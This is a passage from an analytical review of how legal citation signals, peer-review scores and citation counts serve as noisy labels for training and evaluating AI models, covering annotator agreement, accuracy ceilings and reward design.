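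None of these scores comes with a human score for comparison. If two judges would often choose differently between "see" and "accord", even a perfect reader could not score close to 1, and 0.40 might be respectable. The newest models in the study, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.20 and 0.21 on the nine signals, about the same as GPT-4o. Both are nearly two years old, so their results are a poor guide to current models. But if judges choose between neighbouring signals largely out of habit, better reasoning alone won't predict their choices.

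### When the definitions change

A citation signal's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. The 10th edition of the *Bluebook* (1958) introduced "see also" and "see generally" as separate signals. The 11th (1967) made them equivalent, the 12th (1976) separated them again, and the 13th (1981) redefined "see also" as a signal of support. An extraction rule that scores every "see also" as +1.5 therefore mislabels some older opinions, always in the same direction.

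The Mistral model that Gupta and colleagues trained scored lower on opinions from the period of the 10th to 13th editions, when the definitions kept changing, and its scores were steady after that. It also scored higher when an edition's definition of a signal was closer to the current one. Changed definitions may not explain the whole gap, because older opinions also differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and three-quarters of the triples come from 2000 to 2020. Since most of the triples are that recent, the changes probably have little effect on training. They would matter much more to a historian who used the model to study whether judges in 1970 disagreed more than judges today.

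Judges don't always follow changes in the manual. The 16th edition (1996) redefined "see" to mean direct support, and the 17th (2000) restored the old meaning. The model's performance on "see" didn't drop in between, which suggests that judges kept using the signal as before. Updating the extraction rule to match the 16th edition would have made the labels worse.

Lawyers also don't all learn from the same manual. Gupta and colleagues state that the *Bluebook*'s main rival, the ALWD manual, keeps its signals. But the Oregon State Bar points out that the first edition of the ALWD manual left out "see also", so lawyers trained on that edition may have used "see" where the *Bluebook* calls for "see also".

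### Transfer to arguments outside law

If a model learns something general about support and opposition from the signals, it should also do better on other arguments. Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral on the two-way version of the task and tested it on two older test sets. ARCT has 445 claims from comments on news articles, each with a reason and two possible assumptions, one linking the reason to the claim and one leading to the opposite conclusion. ArguAna has 1,401 debate arguments, each paired with a counterargument. The ArguAna score is recall, the share of counterarguments that the model identifies as weakening the argument.

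The researchers also trained a control model on the same triples with random labels, to estimate how much of the gain came from the model simply learning to follow the instructions.

| Model | ARCT (F1) | ArguAna (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on true signals | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on random labels | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on the test's own data | 0.86 | 0.98 |
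| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.82 | 0.95 |

On ArguAna, true labels raised recall by 17 points and random labels by 13. The four-point difference is slightly larger than the margins of error, so it is probably real. But every correct answer in ArguAna is "weakens", so a model that always gave this answer would score 1.0. The random-label model seems to have nearly always done so. If it ignored the text and answered "weakens" 89% of the time, it would score 0.89 on ArguAna and about 0.41 on ARCT, where half of the answers are "strengthens". It scored 0.42 on ARCT.

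ArguAna therefore provides almost no evidence about transfer, because it cannot distinguish a model that reads better from one that objects more readily. The claim rests on ARCT, a single test of comments by newspaper readers, where the true signals added a modest seven points, with a margin of error of about three points on each score. A control trained on accurate labels from another field would show whether legal signals in particular were responsible. GPT-4o did better on both tests without any of this training, so the practical benefit was a cheaper model rather than a more capable one.

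### Are judges the best annotators?

Gupta and colleagues call judges arguably the most expert annotators available for this task. Judges research the precedents and decide a real dispute, which no hired annotator can match. The signals also matter to courts. Robbins (1999), in a law review article on "cf.", notes that judicial opinions cite the *Bluebook*'s rules on signals more often than any of its other citation rules, though he concedes that its definitions of the signals may be poor.

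Experts may not label carefully, however. The State Bar of Arizona tells lawyers that they will probably be fine most of the time with "see" or no signal at all. If judges and their clerks take the same approach, then "see", which accounts for 56% of the triples, covers a wide range of support.

Unlike a hired annotator, a judge also has to justify a result, which is a reason to describe supporting cases as closer than they are and contrary ones as less relevant. In *Lenarz*, the majority and the dissent disagreed about *United States v. Levy*, an earlier case on disclosed trial strategy. The majority read *Levy* as presuming harm whenever the prosecution learns the strategy, while the dissent thought the presumption applied only if the government had intruded on purpose. The two sides would have labelled *Levy* differently for the same case.

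These objections would matter less if somebody had measured the errors. Gupta and colleagues inspected some examples by hand to check that the extracted argument gave enough context, but they report no gold set. As evidence of quality, they note that the most-cited cases set well-known procedural standards and that judges often use negative signals when citing *Solem v. Helm*, which the Supreme Court later narrowed. This shows that the overall pattern makes sense, but it doesn't measure how many individual labels are wrong. Checking a random sample of 400 triples would estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points. Yang and colleagues valued a lawyer's judgment at about $16, so one judgment per triple would cost about $6,400.

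A French study shows how much the experts in such a sample might disagree. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) looked for passages in which a court applies an article of the Civil Code without naming it. They first trained a search model on passages that do cite an article, hiding the article numbers, so that the explicit citations served as labels for learning to find implicit ones. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then filtered the candidates, and legally trained experts judged 1,015 of those it accepted. Two experts agreed on only 66.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A third expert settled the 339 disagreements, rejecting the candidate in 93% of them.

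The best combination of models matched the final labels on 77% of the pairs, with an F1 of 0.70. One of the two original experts matched the final labels on about 75%. The models wrongly labeled 14.3% of the true negatives as positive where the experts had disagreed, compared with 8.4% where they had agreed. Disputed pairs accounted for 45 of the 66 false positives, partly because they make up a third of the data but contain 56% of the true negatives. The models' confidence was about the same on disputed pairs as on the rest, so it was a poor guide to which answers an expert should check.

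The low agreement partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. In a separate sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the two experts agreed on 98. Agreement on citation signals could likewise be high when the choice is between "see" and "but see" and low when it is between "see" and "accord". The court record can't be used to check this, because it contains only one author's choice of signal for each citation.

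### Other records that courts and publishers keep

Citators, which are commercial services such as Shepard's and KeyCite, record many of the negative judgments that signals do not show. Their editors read new opinions and flag earlier cases that later courts have overruled, criticised or distinguished. Distinguishing a precedent means holding that it does not govern the facts at hand, which judges normally do in prose. An editor's flag records this treatment, but it depends on the editor's interpretation as well as the judge's.

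The editors make mistakes. Hellyer, a law librarian, checked the main services in 2018 and found that they missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) turned his corrected labels into a test of 239 citations. At least one service had flagged each citation as negative, but ten were not negative, and 46 had more than one acceptable label.

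Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct one of five broad categories for 79.1% of the citations, and GPT-5-mini chose the correct finer label for 67.7%. These figures overstate the models' ability. "Limited or distinguished" is an acceptable answer for 156 of the 239 citations, so a program that always gave that answer would score 65%. Gemini missed 30% of the cases that a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated, the mistake most likely to hurt a lawyer. The test also leaves out citations that Hellyer thought reasonable experts might label differently, and these were probably the hardest.

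CaseHOLD (Zheng et al., 2021) used the bracketed notes earlier. In each of its more than 53,000 examples, a model reads a passage from an opinion and picks the correct statement of the cited case's holding from several candidates. The correct answer is what the judge wrote, so nobody had to assign numbers to it. But the task measures whether a model can match a holding to a passage, and it contains no opposing cases for the model to recognise.

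Court metadata provide even simpler labels. *From Citations to Criticality* (Stern et al., 2024) uses two labels for the importance of Swiss rulings to predict which cases will influence later law. The first is whether the court published the ruling as a "leading decision". The president of the department makes that choice, usually when the ruling interprets the law in a new way. The second label counts later citations and gives recent ones more weight, so a citation from 2012 counts half as much as one from 2023. The two labels are less independent than they look, because the second covers only leading decisions, which lawyers find more easily and so probably cite more.

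The Swiss outcome labels have a different problem. Stern and colleagues reduced each ruling to approval or dismissal, and put partial successes into one class or the other. The models had to predict this outcome from the facts as described in the court's own ruling, not in the original complaint. A clerk who expects an appeal to fail may describe the facts accordingly, and a model could learn to predict the outcome from the clerk's wording. *LEXam* (2025) avoids court records and tests models on university law exams, with reference answers by professors.

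### Labels that experts made on purpose

Political scientists and legal scholars have spent decades coding American court decisions by hand. Trained coders follow written definitions to record details such as each case's subject, its outcome, and whether the result was liberal or conservative. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda et al., 2025) turned two of the resulting databases into 260 classification tasks covering 24,916 cases. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the coders' labels, was right 87% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested, reached 78% without such training. Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025, so newer models may have narrowed or closed the gap.

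For some tasks, these databases also report how often two coders agreed. Coders agreed on the general subject of 97.6% of cases, and the trained model matched the database on 93.2%, after an adjustment that makes the figures comparable. On one measure of a decision's political direction, the coders agreed on 94% of cases and the model matched the database on 80.5%. The coders' high agreement shows that the model's lower score on the second task reflects its errors, not just an ambiguous task, but no such agreement figure exists for the *Bluebook* signals.

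The agreement rate is too strict an upper limit on a model's score, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it a natural one. Suppose two coders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability a, and make their mistakes independently. They agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 76% of cases, each is right about 86% of the time, and a perfect model would match either coder's answers in about 86% of cases. A model that scores above the agreement rate may therefore be more accurate than one coder.

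Hand-coded labels are expensive, but a small number can be enough. On seven of ten selected tasks, a small model trained on a few hundred examples matched or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* (Smywiński-Pohl, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) used 27,000 sentences about the meaning of 42 legal terms, with each sentence labelled by two law students. In a preliminary test, limiting the training data to 1,000 sentences per term made almost no difference, but the average term has only about 640, so the limit removed little of the data.

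This weakens the argument for mining millions of signals to train one classifier. At $16 a judgment, lawyers could have labelled all 15,948 triples in the main experiments for about $255,000. Five hundred expert labels for a narrower question would cost about $8,000 and could come with a measured agreement rate. The mined signals are most useful for work too large to code by hand, such as tracing how thousands of precedents gained or lost support over several decades.

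## Peer-review scores and reports

Each citation signal comes from a single judge, but journals and scientific conferences usually ask several experts to judge the same paper. On two occasions, a conference had two whole committees judge the same papers, and those experiments show how much a peer-review label depends on who gave it.

### What a review holds and who can read it

NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences in machine learning, a field that publishes much of its best work at conferences. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reproduces the conference's 2014 review form. Reviewers scored each paper's quality from 1 to 10 on a scale that defined every number, with 6 meaning "marginally above the acceptance threshold". They also marked the paper's likely impact as high or low, rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and commented on soundness, clarity,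 originality and significance. The authors then answered the criticisms in a rebuttal, and the reviewers discussed the paper. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a group of papers, settled the decision with the conference's chairs.

Most public reviews come from OpenReview, a website on which many conferences run their reviewing. The scoring scale has changed over time, so scores from different years may not be comparable. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) covers 134,912 reviews of 36,113 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. In 2020 reviewers could choose only 1, 3, 6 or 8, so the next score below 6 was 3. Since 2022 it has been 5. OpenReview also overwrites old scores, so many copies of the data hold only the final ones, which reviewers settled after reading each other's opinions. If a builder pairs the final version of a paper with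 its first reviews, those reviews may describe faults that the authors have already fixed.

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) describes three large machine-learning conferences' policies on publishing reviews. ICLR publishes all papers and their reviews, including rejected papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and those of rejected papers if their authors choose to release them. ICML kept all its reviews private until 2025. The journal *Nature* announced in 2025 that it would publish anonymous reviews with every paper it prints, which excludes reviews of rejected papers.

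Reviews from NeurIPS or *Nature* are therefore selective labels. They cover papers that got in, so they would give a model few examples of fatal criticisms. Much of the research uses ICLR for this reason, and its findings are therefore mostly about machine learning. Other fields are unlikely to follow ICLR soon. Only 27.1% of the 2,385 people Rao and colleagues surveyed, nearly all from machine learning, supported releasing rejected manuscripts. Respondents' main worry was that later reviewers would hold the rejection against a paper. About 30% said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences, so ICLR's record has gaps too. Authors also withdrew about a quarter of the 2025 submissions in Huang's data, leaving scores without a decision.

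### Two committees, one paper

As the 2014 NeurIPS chairs, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
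| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run its review again. Agreement was lowest on the papers rated most highly. In 2021, one of two committees chose 29 papers for talks and other special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

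Many of the splits were close calls. Area chairs in 2021 could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the split rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. These could not produce a split, and Huang calculates that excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%.

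Cortes and Lawrence also divided each score into three parts: an opinion of the paper that all reviewers share (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general harshness or leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper (1.27). Correcting for harshness or leniency therefore removes little of the noise, and about half of the remaining variance comes from individual opinion.

Nobody has run a third experiment of this kind at NeurIPS or ICLR. Huang instead used ICLR's ordinary scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree. The estimates were 20% to 25%, with no reliable trend over nine years, even though submissions grew 24-fold. Huang also tested the method on the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper. It predicted 21.9% disagreement, below the observed 26.6%, so the true figures for ICLR may be somewhat higher than estimated.

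The problem predates these conferences and also occurs outside machine learning. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a study that resubmitted published papers to the same journals that had printed them. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the nine papers that went through review again, mostly for serious flaws in method.

### The best score a model can reach

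These split rates limit how well any model can predict a committee's decision from the paper alone. By the same calculation as for the two legal coders, a split rate of 23% means that each committee would depart about 13% of the time from the decision most committees would reach, if errors are independent and equally likely on every paper. A model that always predicted the majority decision would therefore match a single committee 87% of the time. A program that rejected every paper would score only ten points lower, at 77%, because the 2021 committees accepted just 22.7% of papers.

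The real limit is probably lower, because some papers are more uncertain than others. If 54% of submissions were certain rejections and committees tossed a coin for the rest, two committees would again disagree on 23% of papers. Each would accept 23% of submissions and reject half of the papers the other accepted. These figures nearly match the 2021 results, yet in this case no model could do better than rejecting every paper.

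The scores allow a more realistic estimate than the decisions alone, which cannot rule out the coin-toss account. This estimate assumes that paper quality and reviewer noise both follow bell curves, and that each committee accepts papers above a cut-off. A correlation of 0.59 between the committees' scores then implies that they disagree on about 22% of papers, close to the observed rate, and that the best possible accuracy is about 84%. A model with a reported accuracy of 90% on a similar mix of papers probably had access to something besides the paper, such as the reviewers' scores.

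Average scores make better labels than decisions because they distinguish a near miss from a hopeless paper. A model that predicted the reviewers' shared opinion exactly would correlate with one committee's average at about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. For a single reviewer's score, the limit is 0.51 to 0.57, based on Huang's reliability estimates of 0.26 to 0.32. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites a study of ICML 2023 in which adjusting scores using authors' rankings of their own submissions brought the scores closer to the papers' expected scores.

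### How much one reviewer notices

The written reports vary even more than the scores. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to split the public reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate claims. Only 34% of one committee's claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews. They estimate that one reviewer mentions about 6% of the distinct issues that would eventually be raised if more reviewers from the same pool read the paper.

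Of the criticisms that could be checked against the paper, the model classified 18% as clearly refuted. It checked the final versions of the papers, so a few of these criticisms may have been fair when the reviewers made them.

A reviewer's report is a poor guide to which flaws a paper does not have. A reviewer who does not mention a weak experiment may have thought it was sound or may have overlooked it. A model trained to reproduce the report gets no credit for catching the problem.

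Liu and colleagues looked for recurring criticisms. They grouped similar claims into checklist items, and chose the level of detail at which agreement between two reviewers of the same paper most exceeded agreement between reviewers of different papers. In a study with 20 participants, the checklist cut the error in ranking papers from 0.48 to 0.22. They measured the error against the ranking from NeurIPS 2021, so the checklist brought participants closer to the average reviewer, though not necessarily closer to the truth.

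### Training a model to review

The most direct way to train on reports is imitation, in which a model reads a paper and learns to predict its human-written review word by word. Reinforcement learning can then reward whole reviews for qualities that imitation does not capture, including agreement with the human scores.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, built a system of this second kind on a small model with 8 billion parameters. They used 4,011 papers from ICLR 2025 for training and validation and 1,000 from ICLR 2026 for testing, and paired each paper's original submission with its initial scores. The model reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and notes. Every strength or weakness in its final review must cite entries in the log.

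The model first learned by imitating a much larger AI model working through papers in this way, rather than by imitating human reports. During reinforcement learning, it then tried the same task several times, and training favored the attempts that scored above the group's average. At first, the reward depended only on whether the model's actions were valid, whether its review was complete, and how close its score was to the human score. A later phase added another AI model's ratings of the review's technical depth and of how well the paper's content supported the criticisms.

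If the model gives score s and the human average is h, the reward for the score is

max(0, 1 − |s − h|/9)

where 9 is the width of the scale from 1 to 10. This is a forgiving reward. A model that gave every paper a 5 would earn 0.78 on a paper whose reviewers averaged 7. It is also the only part of the reward that came from human reviewers.

On the test papers, the trained model averaged 0.88 on this measure, so it was typically about 1.1 points from the human average. AI-Scientist-v2, running on a 397-billion-parameter model with no training on reviews, reached 0.83, or about 1.5 points. The small model trained on thousands of scored papers was therefore less than half a point closer to the human average than the large one.

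The reviews as a whole also compared well with those of larger systems. Across five measures, four of them rated by AI judges, the trained small model averaged 0.57. TreeReview, the strongest competing system, averaged 0.55 using the 397-billion-parameter model without training. ProReviewer's method averaged 0.60 on that same large model, also without training, so the method's advantage does not depend on learning from human scores. Five experienced reviewers compared reviews of 50 papers and preferred the trained small model's on three of four qualities. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from producing usable reviews more often, as their share rose from 29% after imitation to 99%. Among the usable reviews, the average score rose by 0.15.

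High agreement with human scores did not mean that a system was good at finding mistakes. DeepReview, a system trained by imitation, scored 0.85 on agreement but caught only 5% of the errors that researchers had planted in a separate set of papers, whereas ProReviewer caught 27%. In an audit of 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews, log entries that were true to the paper supported 84%. Most of the failures came from misread tables or from explanations that the paper never gave.

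In *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) trained another 8-billion-parameter model on only 234 papers, including 80 from biology and 24 from the physical sciences. The model's reward doesn't use the human scores. Small classifiers check whether a review covers aspects such as criticism, praise, methods and suggestions, and others check whether it agrees with AI-written notes on the paper's figures and novelty. The researchers trained the agreement classifiers on sentences from human reviews, but an AI model supplied the labels.

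The resulting reviews covered more aspects in total than those of six other systems, some of them built on much larger models. During training, however, criticism tended to fall as agreement with the novelty notes rose. The reward for covering an aspect is also the same whether a criticism is true or false, so the fuller reviews may not have been more accurate.

### Scores and what happened later

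If review scores measure quality, they should partly predict how a paper fares afterwards. Cortes and Lawrence compared the quality scores of NeurIPS 2014 submissions with their citations seven years later. The correlation was almost zero (0.05) among the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they traced. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

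Part of that difference is probably statistical, because acceptance removes most low-scoring papers and a correlation shrinks when one of the measures varies little. But the correlation is also weak in a larger collection that includes both accepted and rejected papers. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, assembled 77,845 reviews of 28,033 papers and found a correlation of 0.14 between human scores and citations after five years. Scores were slightly lower for papers with unusual combinations of ideas (a correlation of −0.10) and for papers that were later cited in place of earlier work (−0.09).

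One of the open models that Akella and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b, had a higher correlation with citations than the reviewers did, at 0.21. The comparison is unfair to the reviewers because any paper with five years of citations was public long before the model was trained, and the training data may have included later work that praised the paper.

Among accepted papers from 2014, reviewers' confidence predicted citations better (0.25) than either the quality score or the separate rating of likely impact (0.16). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use. Popular topics could produce the same pattern, because more reviewers know them well and more researchers cite them. Giving more weight to confident reviewers may therefore favor clear writing and familiar topics. In Akella and colleagues' collection,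 high confidence was most common with scores from 3 to 6, although most scores fall in or near that range anyway.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Noise of this kind averages out over many papers, but favoritism does not. Famous institutions benefit when reviewers can see who wrote a paper. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a randomized trial at an economics journal in which hiding the authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for top-ranked institutions.

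ICLR hides authors' names during review, but authors may post their papers publicly before the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the cut-off. At equal scores, papers without an author from one of the 25 top-ranked institutions were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points for papers with a public preprint that could have revealed the authors, and 0.2 points for papers without one. It arose mainly in area chairs' decisions, and reviewers' scores showed no reliable difference.

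A stricter test, which shuffled the institutions at random, showed that chance could explain the gap for 2019 to 2025. The researchers then ran the same analysis on ICLR 2026 data they had not yet examined and found a 2.8-point gap that passed the test. A real effect is therefore fairly likely.

It is harder to tell whether the effect is unfair. Accepted papers from less prestigious authors later received fewer citations than others with the same scores, the opposite of what we would expect if area chairs had held those authors to a higher standard. The area chairs may have used the institution as a rough guide to quality, which anonymous review is supposed to prevent, or prestige may attract citations by itself. Either way, average scores are again safer labels than decisions, because the preference seems to enter after the scoring.

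### What a field rewards

Journals leave a simpler record, because where a paper was published is public even when its reviews are not. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained small models to predict where an article was published. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without the methods or results. Each field had 2,094 to 5,593 training pitches.

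Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy for the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Of the tenth of predictions the models were most confident about, an average of 95% were correct. For management, the researchers also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort pitches. Individually they were right 36% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 42% of the pitches without a tie. Eleven leading AI models from March 2026 averaged 31% without further training, and the best of the trained models reached 59%.

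The experts had a harder task than the model, which had trained on 4,479 management pitches with the answers. Each expert rated eight pitches without such practice. A journal's tier also describes the journal rather than the individual paper. If top journals favor certain topics or kinds of theory, a model can learn those preferences without judging whether an idea is good. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface features revealed the tier, untrained models would also do well. But an untrained model hasn't been shown which features go with which tier, so its failure doesn't rule out this explanation.

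Reinforcement learning did worse here than direct training on the labels. A model that learned to reason in writing before choosing a tier was right on only 40% of the management pitches. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that editors' judgment is hard to put into words. But the result would be just as likely if the labels depend partly on fashion, which reasoning about an idea's merits would not reveal.

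Researchers interpret these records in two ways. The first is to treat a review as a noisy measurement of a paper's quality, which can be improved with more reviewers, better calibration and the removal of bias. Planned experiments such as those at NeurIPS fit this view, as do criticisms that the reviewed paper's own text refutes, since those are plainly mistakes. The second is to treat reviews and publication decisions as evidence of what a field rewards. Gong and colleagues do this when they call a journal's tier a proxy for the field's evaluation rather than for true quality. Liu and colleagues come close to this view because they define the correct score as the average opinion of all eligible reviewers.

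Whether disagreement between reviewers is treated as noise affects what counts as an improvement. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI models agree with each other more than human committees do, which looks like progress if disagreement is only measurement noise. But Cortes and Lawrence warn that two committees could agree perfectly by counting references. They add that when a review process makes mistakes, inconsistent mistakes at least do not exclude the same kind of paper every time.

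On present evidence, peer-review scores and decisions are better treated as evidence of what the field rewarded than as measurements of quality. They predict other reviewers' opinions moderately well but hardly predict later influence, although citations are a doubtful test of quality. Specific criticisms are better suited to measuring quality, because somebody can check them against the paper. The distinction also matters when standards change. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It rated about 50% too many of them "exceptional", probably because top journals had become harder to get into. The older record is out of date as a measurement of quality and needs recalibrating, but it may still be accurate evidence of what the field rewarded at the time.

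## Citation counts and citation contexts as judgments of research

Peer reviewers judge a paper before other scientists have tried to use it. Citations come later, from researchers who chose to mention the paper in their own work, and they build up in every field, including those that keep their reviews private. Developers take two signals from them. A citation count is the number of later papers that refer to a paper, for whatever reason. A citation context is the text around one such reference, which may show whether the citing author adopted the method, disputed the result or only listed the paper among others on the same topic.

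Most people who cite scientific papers are qualified to judge them, and a program can easily count the references. But a scientific citation has no prescribed meaning, unlike "but see" in a court opinion, and scientists rarely face consequences for citing carelessly.

### Predicting which paper gets more citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citation counts as labels on a large scale. Its method, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that the preferences come from what a community has already done, in this case citing papers, instead of from hired annotators. A judge model learns to predict which of two papers has more citations, then serves as the reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas.

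Tong and colleagues built the training data for their dataset, SciJudgeBench, from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. Older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations regardless of merit, so the researchers paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 75 does not because the difference is only 25% of the higher count. This process produced 720,341 training pairs, 83% of them from physics.

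The judge reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing and picks one. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, it sees each pair in both orders and must pick the right paper both times to score. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero. The table shows results for the best version, which has 30 billion parameters.

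| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

On the first test, GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model not trained on the pairs, scored 81.6%. The judge's lead was 11 pairs out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The judge was ahead in physics (81.2% to 77.4%), the source of most of its training pairs, and behind in computer science (83.5% to 87.5%). A majority vote of three slightly older general models scored 84.4%, though they may have seen each pair in only one order. As with the legal citation signals, the main benefit of the labels was that a small model trained on them could match a large one.

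Training raised the judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers from the last four months of 2025. These papers came out after the release of the judge's base model, so the judge was predicting and not just remembering.

All of these tests are easier than most real choices. In the first, the citation counts differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. The ICLR test compares papers from the top tenth by review score with papers from the bottom tenth, and excludes those on which reviewers disagreed or felt unsure. The median gap in score is 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. This large gap helps explain why a judge trained on citations can predict review scores so well, even though Akella and colleagues found only a weak correlation between citations and review scores.

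### Merit, prestige or fashion

The judge never sees the authors' names, but an abstract can reveal where a paper came from. One test pair compares Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with an academic tool for extracting information from documents. The judge chose the Gemini report, and its written reasoning mentioned "brand power". In another pair, it chose a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 over a method with computer-checked proofs, partly because fewer researchers work on such proofs. Tong and colleagues count this choice as a success because the judge followed "benchmark salience and broad community relevance" and did not overvalue rigor in a small subfield. Both choices matched the citation counts, but the judge could have made them without assessing which paper was better science.

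Two controls test whether prestige or topic explains the judge's accuracy. The first uses 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer science professor and come from the same subfield and quarter. The second uses 245 pairs of papers with closely similar titles and abstracts. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the judge learned more than which departments are famous and which topics are popular. However, papers that share a professor can have very different co-authors, and papers on similar topics can differ in how fashionable their methods are. Tong and colleagues accept that the controls cannot remove every bias.

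The test of online attention is ambiguous too. It uses Altmetric scores, which combine mentions from sources such as social media, news and policy documents. The judge may do well on this test because it has learned what attracts notice, or because good papers attract both readers and citations.

Some of what draws citations is common to several fields. A judge trained only on computer science improved by 6.5 points in physics, compared with 16.8 points for the judge trained on all fields. The gap may come from customs particular to physics, but it may also reflect the size of the computer science training set, which was about a tenth that of the full set.

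### Rewarding ideas for predicted citations

Tong and colleagues then trained an idea generator, which reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes the title and abstract of a possible follow-up. It produces eight ideas for each paper. A smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters, compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. In a group of G ideas, the reward for idea i is its win rate

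r(i) = [sum of s(i, j) over all other ideas j]/(G − 1)

where s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers idea i to idea j and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are only four ideas. A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Training favors A and B, whose rewards are above the group's average. With one winner per comparison, that average is always 1/2, whether the ideas are all excellent or all useless. The reward can rank ideas, but it cannot show that any of them is worth pursuing.

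Three general language models evaluated the generator by voting on which of two ideas would collect more citations. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 papers. When Tong and colleagues instead used an untrained judge as the reward model, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. Two equally good generators would each win 50%, so 23 of the 31.5 points gained, most of the improvement, did not need the citation labels. Learning from citations added the other 8.5 points. On papers from later months, it added 12.5 points.

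Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, but the generated abstracts describe successful experiments. One winning abstract reports that a new training method recovers more correct answers than the standard one. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the three voters, favored this idea partly because it was "better-branded". The voters also answered the same question, word for word, as the judge that rewarded the generator during training.

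A majority vote among language models may largely reflect their shared preferences. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) collected ratings of 2,000 research ideas from three language models and two doctoral researchers, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. The reward models trained on ratings from Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each predicted the other language model's preferences about 91% of the time. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings predicted the researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time, while those trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75% of the time. Two people are a very small sample, but the result is a reason to doubt that scientists would have picked the same winners as a majority of language models.

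*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) instead tests ideas against later research. Jiang gave idea generators only the literature available up to a certain date, then matched their ideas to real papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if the matching papers earned citations and appeared at good venues. A system that searched the literature produced ideas scoring 2.5 times as high as one that did not, while a language model acting as judge found no significant difference between the two. Ideas that the language model rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. However, a good idea that nobody happened to pursue scores no better than a bad one on this measure.

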